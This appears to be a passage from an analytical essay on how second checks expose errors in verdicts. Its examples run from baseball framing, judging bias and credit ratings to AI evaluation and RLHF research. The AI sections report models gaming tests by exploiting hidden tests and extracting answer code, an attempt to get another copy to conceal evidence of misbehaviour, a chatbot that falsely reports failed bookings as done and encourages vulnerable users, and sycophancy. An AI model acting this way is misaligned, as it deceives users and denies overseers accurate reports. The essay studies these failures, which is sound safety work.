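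Under the conditions of Theorem 5.1, a fully capable agent must be an evaluation simulator. Theorem 5.2 is weaker. It shows only that developers cannot be certain of avoiding an evaluation simulator, and it gives no probability, so it proves less than the paper's title suggests.

Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either of them. A method that keeps training until the agent reaches some level of skill is not indifferent between a skilled agent and an unskilled one, but it may still be indifferent between two equally skilled agents of which only one is honest. A critic could object, with some justification, that the theorem then comes close to the claim that developers who don't know whether their method favours honesty cannot be sure of getting an honest agent. But the theorem still shows that perfect feedback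 in training would not be enough. Anyone who thinks a method is safe has to name some feature of it, other than its reward, that favours the honest agent.

Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the system's answer affects only its reward. The engineer forms her own view of the code, and the system gains by predicting it. The theorem doesn't cover a system whose answer changes her mind, as when a chatbot invents a source to convince a rater. Such a system has more ways to win approval, so it would be surprising if honesty were better rewarded there, but ruling that out would take a further proof. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, but a real system might have no concept that matches the question.

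### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem predicts how often real training produces an evaluation simulator. Real systems are not perfectly capable, and training may favour some solutions over others for reasons unrelated to the reward. A direct translator may or may not be simpler to learn than a system that also has to model its evaluator. Experiments on trained models can provide some evidence about this.

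Developers can also make a hidden fact observable. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, whose position astronomers had calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before any of them knowingly saw it. In September 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from the predicted place. Until then, nobody could have checked an answer about Neptune's exact position by looking. A developer with a better instrument can likewise check answers she previously had to take on trust, although Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever be observable.

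The other possibility they leave for future work is to use signals from inside the model. Their impossibility result concerns training methods that depend only on the agent's behaviour. A human simulator and a direct translator behave identically in training but compute their answers differently, so a method that could detect the difference could favour one over the other.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes some proposals of this kind. A human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning, so it presumably contains some description of how people think. Developers could train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and become suspicious if that activity helped a lot. But an honest reporter also needs some such description, since it has to answer in terms people understand. The test would have to distinguish representing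 what people mean by "the diamond is still there" from predicting when they will believe it.

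## Cases where a second check exposed what the verdicts hid

A baseball catcher can win strikes by how he catches the ball. If a pitch arrives just below the strike zone, he can catch it from underneath and lift his glove slightly as the ball lands, so that the umpire behind him sees a ball held inside the zone. Players call this framing. A catcher who frames a bad pitch into a strike is exploiting the judge, because he improves the call without improving the pitch. Some framing is more innocent. Stabbing at a pitch inside the zone can lose a strike that the pitcher earned, and a steadier glove prevents that.

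For most of baseball's history, the records contained the call but not the path of the pitch, so a framed strike looked like any other. Many people in the game believed some catchers were better at framing, but nobody could measure the difference.

By 2008 every major league park had PITCHf/x, a set of cameras that tracked each pitch. Analysts could then calculate how often umpires called a strike at each location when the batter didn't swing. Suppose umpires call strikes on 40 per cent of these pitches at one spot just off the plate, but one catcher gets 55 strikes from 100 pitches there. He has gained 15 strikes. An analyst adds up these gains over every location and multiplies the total by the value of turning a ball into a strike, roughly an eighth of a run. A catcher with 160 extra strikes in a season has saved his team about 20 runs.

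Some of the early estimates were larger than that. Mike Fast's *Spinning Yarn* (2011), an article for the website Baseball Prospectus, estimated that José Molina, a light-hitting catcher, saved about 35 runs per 120 games compared with an average catcher. Analysts usually count ten runs as one win, so Molina's framing, which the official statistics did not record, was worth three or four wins. The league did not change the calls, but clubs started paying for framing. Tampa Bay signed Molina that winter, when he was 36.

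The method compares each catcher with the average, so it would give everyone a score of zero if all catchers framed equally well. An analyst has to compare the pitch with the strike zone itself to find errors that every catcher causes.

### The 2026 challenge system

Until 2026, a strike call won by the catcher's framing stood even when the cameras showed that the pitch had missed the strike zone. Players can now challenge the call by tapping their cap or helmet right away. According to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), a team keeps its challenge if the cameras show that the call was wrong and loses it otherwise. A team that begins an extra inning with no challenges left gets one more.

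*ABS Dashboard* (2026), on the league's statistics site Baseball Savant, gives the exact zone the cameras need. The zone is 17 inches wide, the width of home plate, and extends from 27 to 53.5 per cent of the player's height. For a batter six feet tall, that is from about 19 to 39 inches above the ground. The batter's stance doesn't affect the zone, so squatting to shrink it would gain him nothing once somebody challenged the call.

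The rulebook's zone, as Tallarita quotes it, is the area over home plate, but the cameras measure the ball only at the middle of the plate. A curveball that clips the bottom of the zone at the front of the plate and drops below it before reaching the middle is a strike under the rulebook but a ball by the cameras' measurement. The cameras are independent of the umpire, but they measure a slightly different fact from the one he is supposed to judge under the rulebook.

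KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* reports that players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 per game. Camera review overturned 5,686 of the challenged calls, or 54 per cent. This percentage doesn't measure the umpires' overall error rate, because players challenge only the calls they think are wrong.

Catchers won 59 per cent of their challenges and batters 49 per cent. Pitchers made only 182 challenges and won 40 per cent of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026), which attributes the catchers' advantage to their steady view from directly behind the plate. The difference matters for framing because a catcher who has just gained an undeserved strike has no reason to appeal. The correction then depends on the batter, who saw the pitch from the side and has about a second to decide.

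Some batters rarely challenge calls. Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay came to the plate 686 times without challenging once. Andy Pages of the Dodgers lost 14 of his 25 challenges, and his manager forbade him to make any more after he lost another in the playoffs. Baseball Savant (2026) counts the wrong calls each player could have challenged but did not.

A rough calculation suggests that framing kept much of its value. Batters' 4,765 challenges turned about 2,300 strikes into balls, or 78 per opposing team. At an eighth of a run each, that is about ten runs per team over the season, and catchers had not framed all of those pitches. The true loss was probably higher, since players save their challenges for important moments, and umpires or catchers may have changed their habits once a camera could correct calls. Even so, ten runs is well short of the 35 that Fast credited to Molina.

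### Bias that was visible in the scores

In ski jumping and figure skating, the evidence of bias was in the scores themselves. International panels in these sports include judges from several countries, who sometimes score their compatriots. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), the economist Eric Zitzewitz compared the score a judge gave a compatriot with the scores other judges gave. Judges scored athletes from their own countries higher. Because the judges were scoring the same performance, its quality cannot explain the difference.

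Zitzewitz then checked how the rest of the panel scored. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014), a later summary, reports that a ski jumper with a compatriot on the panel got a higher score from that judge but slightly lower scores from the other four, and ended up no better off. In figure skating, the other judges also gave higher scores when a skater had a compatriot on the panel, and these accounted for most of the skater's advantage. Zitzewitz took this as evidence that judges were trading votes, sometimes across events, since skaters also benefited from having compatriots on the panels of other competitions.

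He traced the difference partly to who chose the judges. For the Olympics, national skating federations picked the most biased judges, whereas ski jumping's international federation picked the least biased, which gave a ski jumping judge who wanted to go a reason to limit his bias at smaller competitions.

Later researchers confirmed the bias in ski jumping but disagreed about its importance. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, in *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, found it in all the major competitions from the 2010/11 season to 2016/17. Science Norway reports that Russian judges gave an estimated 0.22 extra style points, while the scores for a single jump typically vary by about 0.3. Amsterdam Business School's *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022) puts the bias at 0.3 points or more, enough to change almost 20 per cent of final rankings.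 But Lyngstad, in *Nationalistic bias in sport performance evaluations*, concluded that it was too small to affect results much. These last two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a ranking also changes when two athletes swap 24th and 25th place.

These studies limit the claim that verdicts hide exploitation. Researchers only had to add each judge's nationality to the scores to find a pattern that the scores alone did not show. They did not remeasure any jumps or spins.

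The method works because the suspected error affects some judges more than others, and researchers know which ones to suspect. If the whole panel overrates a famous skater, comparing judges will not reveal it, just as comparing raters could not reveal an invented source that fooled them all. The comparison also does not show what the right score was. BuzzFeed News points out that a judge who scores compatriots higher may simply prefer her region's style of skating, and may not know that she does it. She could therefore be biased even if nobody exploited her.

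### Hiding the judges' names

After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union (ISU) stopped revealing which judge had given which score. Zitzewitz recounts that it also removed this information from the online score sheets of earlier competitions. The ISU began dropping three of the twelve judges' scores at random. When the statistician Jay Emerson noticed that this had changed who won a medal, the ISU appears to have responded by scrambling the order of the scores on each sheet.

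The ISU defended anonymity with the usual argument for a secret ballot. If nobody can see how a judge voted, she can promise her vote to another federation and then break her word, so the promise is worth less. But anonymity also stops outsiders from catching her if she keeps the promise.

Under anonymity, Zitzewitz could no longer match scores to judges, but he could still test whether skaters did better when a compatriot was on the panel. He found that the bias grew by about 20 per cent. His paper on the reform, *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2012), describes the increase only as slight, so the safer conclusion is that hiding the names did not reduce the bias.

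The ISU's members voted in 2014 to keep judges anonymous (Associated Press, *ISU rejects proposals to amend age limits*, 2014), but reversed the policy before the 2016–17 season. In 2018 the ISU set up independent panels to look for national bias in the scores at major competitions (Associated Press, *ISU passes series of technical reforms for figure skating*).

In halfpipe freestyle skiing, skiers perform tricks and each judge scores every run out of 100. Until the 2018/19 season, officials averaged the scores of all five judges. They then moved to panels of at least six and began discarding the highest and lowest scores, which appear crossed out in the published results.

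In *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) compared 29,383 scores from before and after the change. Under the old system, judges gave compatriots 0.43 points more than the rest of the panel did in men's competitions and 0.58 more in women's. After the change, they gave compatriots 0.21 points more in women's competitions and slightly less than the rest of the panel did in men's. Most of the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

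Discarding the highest and lowest scores limits the effect of a biased score, but a judge can still gain by giving one. Suppose five judges give a run 86, 87, 87, 88 and 89, and the sixth thinks it is worth 87. With the highest and lowest scores removed, the average is 87.25. If she gives her compatriot 95 instead, officials discard the 95, but the 89 now counts, and the average rises to 87.75. If all six scores counted, her 95 would have raised the average by 1.33 points instead of 0.5.

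Krumer and colleagues suggest that reputation explains the change, because a judge who wants to look fair doesn't want people to see her score crossed out. Soon afterwards, skiing also introduced an automatic alert for scores far from the others, which may have helped, although the spread of scores for each run did not narrow. Skiing had made it easier to see when a judge departed from the panel, while skating's changes had made this harder to trace.

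### Credit ratings before 2008

Before 2008, a buyer of mortgage securities had to wait years to learn whether the rating had been right, whereas anyone can compare the judges' scores for a run on the same day. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the payments in layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbed losses first, so the top one could get the highest rating, AAA, even if many of the mortgages were risky. Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) often repeated the process with tranches from other pools.

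An AAA rating was an estimate that default was very unlikely, but it also had legal effect. Under a rule that American bank regulators adopted in 2001, a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home mortgages it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of mortgage securities rated in the top two grades.

Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Standard & Poor's put the chance of an AAA-rated CDO defaulting within five years at 0.12 per cent, and that about 28 per cent did.

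The size of the error depends on the security and on the check. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. But a downgrade is another verdict from the same agency. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, measured investors' losses on privately issued securities backed by home mortgages and found that the AAA-rated ones had lost an average of 2.3 per cent by 2013. That is a poor result for an investment sold as almost risk-free, but much milder than the downgrades suggest.

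Defaults alone also do not show that the agencies had been careless. A nationwide fall in house prices hits thousands of mortgages together, so thousands of failures may reflect one piece of bad luck. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, Journal of Finance, 2012) provides better evidence by comparing the ratings of 916 CDOs with a leading agency's own model. The agency often made adjustments outside the model that enlarged the AAA portion of the deal. Before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default standard for AA, the next grade down. After accounting for both the adjustments and the looser default standard, Griffin and Tang found that the average AAA tranche had the protection appropriate to BBB, the lowest investment grade.

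The deals with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades, which makes it harder to blame the housing market alone. The issuers also paid for the ratings, so an agency that refused a generous one risked losing the business. If an agency knowingly gave in to that pressure, it misled the investors and regulators who relied on the rating.

In the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, Congress told federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules. This removed much of the ratings' legal force, but people could still use them as estimates. In 2015 Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle federal and state lawsuits over its ratings.

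### Three scores for one AI model

An automated scorer can be wrong in the same way as an umpire, and finding its errors does not always reveal the right score. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR 2026). This is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

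The scorer recorded some passes that GPT-5.6 Sol had not earned. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same testing setup, though it cautions that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect the rate.

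The estimate depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. When a model cheats, its answer is not evidence of its ability, but it may still have been able to solve the problem itself. Marking the attempt as a failure may therefore understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success treats cheating as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, although it seems more neutral than the other two options.

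METR therefore judged the model's capabilities from other evidence. Benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress suggested that the model was not far ahead of other leading systems. METR concluded that it could not fully automate AI research. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, and cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

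All three estimates also depend on METR having recognised the cheating. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. But OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

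## What happened when language models were trained on human approval

Approval alone cannot show whether training has improved a model, so researchers use questions whose answers they can establish independently and compare the raters' verdicts with those answers. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models much weaker than today's.

### What raters notice

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied the ratings themselves before turning to training. Crowdworkers read news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A second group looked for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A regression then estimated how much each kind of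 error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misreporting the material in the request lowered it much less.

The raters were paying attention, because when the researchers slipped in an answer to a different request, raters scored it below the genuine answer more than 97 per cent of the time. They also agreed closely about which answers were refusals (0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement), but less closely about factual errors (0.64). Refusals are easy to recognise, whereas finding an error such as a wrong date usually means looking it up.

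In the next experiment, the models received a hidden instruction to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and Hosking and his colleagues checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. They concede that this independent check was not strictly unbiased. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the text sounded confident. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious texts than in the ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers reported more.

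A model trained on such ratings could learn to sound confident. Confidence and overall score were strongly correlated, at 0.68. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more confident than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. But the two models differ in size, training data and many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

### More approval without more accuracy

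Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on a reward meant to approximate human approval, then hired people to judge the results. In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The independent check was the answer several people had agreed on with no time limit. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

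Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. A pilot study showed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. This reward matched the raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters matched each other.

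The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had the passage and three minutes for each question, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
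| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three. The middle row is b in the earlier formula for the approval rate, and it rose by 18 to 24 points. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the rise.

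Readers who judged the model trained on the task-specific reward did worse than chance. Even before the model was trained, readers were wrong 43 per cent of the time, which suggests that three minutes was too short to check much of the passage. Lack of effort does not seem to explain the decline, since readers used the full three minutes for both models and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Between 71 and 90 per cent of raters, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

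Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs fooled raters far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

After RLHF, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with more plausible evidence, some of it invented. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that students looked for first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the students wrote but only 27 per cent of the full tests, compared with 58 per cent for the original model's program.

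The impossibility theorems leave open whether signals from inside a model could expose it. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe almost perfectly detected bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

### What the judge could see

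The experiment became a standard example of RLHF going wrong by itself, but its setup has turned out to be unusual. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the code for the reading task and noticed that the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time. The code was cutting each passage off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer. The model being trained could therefore seldom work out the right answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all, so it had no way to recognise a right answer.

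Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. The reward again rose during training, but this time accuracy rose too, from 49 to 72 per cent.

To see how much the passage had contributed, they kept the newer model and removed the full passage again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain had depended on the passage. When they reran the original code, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but this time it did not, which undercuts their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the fall. A model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays near chance still has the problem Wen and colleagues described.

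The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers, who wrote that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. The researchers said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters with little time cannot check a long article either. The critics answered that the original paper had not mentioned any of this and had presented its methods as standard practice.

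The critics are right about that claim. Few developers would deliberately train a model to answer questions about text it cannot see, so the reading results are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. People still approved more wrong answers from the trained model, and nobody has repeated that part of the study with the corrected setup. The programming results are more reliable. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but even the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

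The corrected run is also some of the best evidence that training on approval can improve a model. The reward model had learned from ordinary votes for the better chatbot answer, not from an answer key. Once it could compare an argument with the passage, higher scores mostly went to correct arguments. However, Chandna and colleagues restored the passage to both models at once, so their results do not show how much of the gain came from giving it to the reward model and how much from giving it to the model being trained.

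The human raters fit the same pattern. The students, who could run the code, made fewer mistakes than the readers both before and after training, and their verdicts correlated moderately (0.49) with whether a program was correct. But they could check only part of what mattered. Rewarding the model for passing a couple of easy tests made it better at passing easy tests, including ones the students made up on the spot.

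### When users are the judges

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users, rather than paid raters, has misled people in practice. Carroll helped lead an earlier experiment on such training, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

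In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it admitted the failure. During training, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, suggest that the trip was a bad idea, or carry on as if it had not tried to book. The researchers had built the error into the scenario, so there was no doubt that the booking had failed. They used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify the chatbot's replies.

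Another scenario involved users who wanted support for something harmful, such as returning to drug use. At first every simulated user rewarded encouragement, and the chatbot learned to give it. Williams and colleagues then made most users reward sensible advice instead. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable and still rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. A person reviewing 100 random conversations would expect to find about two with vulnerable users. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

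These users were much simpler than real people. The researchers had another model write the vulnerable users' descriptions to imply that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of raters, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with real users. More encouragingly, when users rewarded good advice, the chatbot kept giving it under the same training.

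Five months later, a related problem reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

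The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

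Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations, which use fixed datasets to test things like maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

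The expert testers were the closest thing to an independent check before the release, because their opinions did not depend on users' ratings. They judged the model by the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. But an expert's impression is also a verdict, and neither account mentions measuring whether the model's advice was sound or whether it helped the people who followed it.

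After the release, OpenAI spent two days monitoring usage, internal signals and further user feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. It does not say which evidence led to that conclusion. Users may therefore have helped to expose the problem with a model that other users had approved in the A/B test. If so, some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users may have noticed what a small group had not, or flattery may be pleasant at first and become irritating later.

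Neither account proves that the ratings caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data, and OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the new signal. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It has since promised to block releases over problems like this one even when A/B tests look good.

### Rankings built from votes

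Users' votes also affect which models the public believes are best. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use. A high score brings publicity, so companies have a reason to build models that appeal to the voters.

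In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model did well on the site. The site's operators then said that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They also said they were adding the publicly released version. The votes may have correctly measured how much visitors liked the customised version, but they were not votes on the model Meta had released.

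*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before Llama 4's release. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best one can benefit from luck. Even if all 27 are equally good, chance will give them different scores, and the highest will probably overstate the model's quality. To test this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

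In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the gap is only noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company can exploit noise by testing several equally good models and publishing only the best score. LMArena's argument that the advantage is small is stronger. It estimated that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 11 points means winning about 51.6 per cent of the time.

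Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several critics disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which enters its own models, and the operators were defending their own site.

New votes remove the effect of luck, but not a weakness that most voters share, such as trusting a confident tone. Whether such a weakness makes the ranking wrong depends on what the ranking is supposed to estimate. LMArena thinks it is good when testing helps companies build models that suit the preferences of millions of people, and a model that wins votes through a pleasing style deserves a high place in a ranking of what people prefer. But someone choosing a model for medical questions wants to know which one gives accurate answers. LMArena's operators have also developed statistical methods to separate the effects of style and sentiment from the rest of a vote.

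Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on data from the site. They trained three copies of a small model, drawing none, 30 per cent or 70 per cent of the examples from Arena conversations, and compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts that Arena users had written. As the share of Arena data increased, the copies' win rate rose from 23.5 to 42.7 to 49.9 per cent. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent.

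The operators objected that a language model had judged the comparisons, so the result does not show that a developer could win more human votes this way. The result also does not show that the model exploited its judge. MMLU is independent of the judge, but it tests different questions, and a model trained on the kind of prompt Arena users write may answer those prompts better without improving at exam questions. Determining whether the model exploited the judge would require checking the answers to the 500 prompts.

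Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish the score of every variant and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. The operators promised neither. They said any company could test several variants if the site had room. If a company had tested more than ten at once, they would label its score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. Willison thought the operators' first response had missed the main point, that hiding the losing scores encourages companies to game the system.

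The site has since become more open about its methods. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, the site lists only models that are generally available to the public, has published its ranking code, and has logged every change of method since July 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also describes a score for AI agents that uses the failure rate of the commands an agent runs on a computer, rather than votes, as its basic evidence. Nobody has to judge whether a command failed, although a command can run without error and still do the wrong thing.

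### Persuasion by stronger models

Wen and colleagues trained small models in 2024, and raters now have to judge far more capable ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared recent AI systems with skilled human persuaders, including world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament. Its four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own topics, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the final experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

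These experiments make it harder to assume that a rater who can resist persuasion by a clever human arguer can resist an AI system equally well. However, they did not test whether training on approval makes a model more persuasive, and none of the participants was rating answers for correctness. People can also be persuaded without being misled. A person who gives money to a children's charity has not made a mistake, and a listener may change her mind because she has heard a good argument.

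Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that the AI systems' advantage came from producing large amounts of information quickly. When they limited an AI system to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. A rater with three minutes to judge an answer would be in a similar position to the people in those conversations, because each extra claim is another she has no time to check. Nobody tested this directly in these experiments, but it would fit the results of Wen and colleagues' study, in which readers used all their time and still approved most of the wrong answers.

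## Training that treats approval as evidence about the goal

A developer could build a learner that treats approval as evidence of what people want, instead of rewarding a model for winning approval. In a comment on *Reward Function Design*, a post on the forum LessWrong about which rewards might produce safe AI systems, paul dfr distinguished two interpretations of a reward signal. On the constitutive interpretation, the agent maximises the signal itself, while on the evidential interpretation, it maximises something else that the signal gives evidence about.

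The commenter is apparently the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx, because de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, defends the same view at greater length. He explains the ordinary case with temporal-difference learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate V of the future reward each situation promises. It corrects the estimate by

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where s is the situation the agent was in, s′ is the next one, and r is the reward it received on the way. Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, which has a reward of 1. The mouse had expected nothing, so δ is 1 and the sound's value goes up. Here r corrects the estimate, and future r is also what V estimates. If a button produced the same r without any cheese, the algorithm would value the button as highly as the cheese.

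In the evidential version, the agent maximises a hidden value θ and observes r = θ + ε, where ε is random error that averages zero. As paul dfr pointed out, an agent that doubts its signal also has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, since it may later learn that it was wrong about what was valuable.

Another participant replied that a reward function is neither constitutive nor evidential. It is whatever function fills a certain slot in the algorithm, and what the trained agent cares about is a separate question. Given unlimited time in a small, fully explored environment, most algorithms produce an agent that maximises the reward. In other settings, the trained agent may not represent the reward at all. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they expect it to ruin their lives, even though it would be highly rewarding. People on the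 forum had disagreed about this for years. LessWrong's *Reward Functions*, an index of posts, lists *Reward is not the optimization target* from July 2022 and another writer's *Reward IS the Optimization Target* from that September.

The objection is right about trained agents, but the distinction still applies to algorithms, because we can ask whether an algorithm treats a tampered reading as success or as bad data. When the other participant asked for examples, the commenter named temporal-difference learning as constitutive and admitted that no well-known algorithm fit the evidential description well.

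Calling the signal evidence also achieves little by itself. According to de Font-Reaulx, under simple conditions, temporal-difference learning still converges on the hidden value if the signal is right on average. In that case, the evidential agent can run the same update as the ordinary one. The algorithm does not converge on the right values if the signal is systematically misleading, as when an agent should eat healthily but its signal responds to sugar.

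Approval can mislead systematically. Suppose a plain answer deserves 7 out of 10 and a flattering one deserves 5, but raters give the flattering answer 3 extra points every time. The plain answer will average 7 and the flattering one 8. A learner that assumes rating errors cancel out will prefer the flattering answer, and more ratings will make it more confident. To choose correctly, it has to know about the 3 points that flattery adds.

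De Font-Reaulx claims that a rational evidential agent would not tamper with its own reward, because it would only be creating misleading evidence for itself. This claim also depends on the agent being able to tell which readings are misleading. Everitt and colleagues' careful agent treated its readings as evidence too, yet it could still settle permanently in the worst state.

### Learning the goal from what people do

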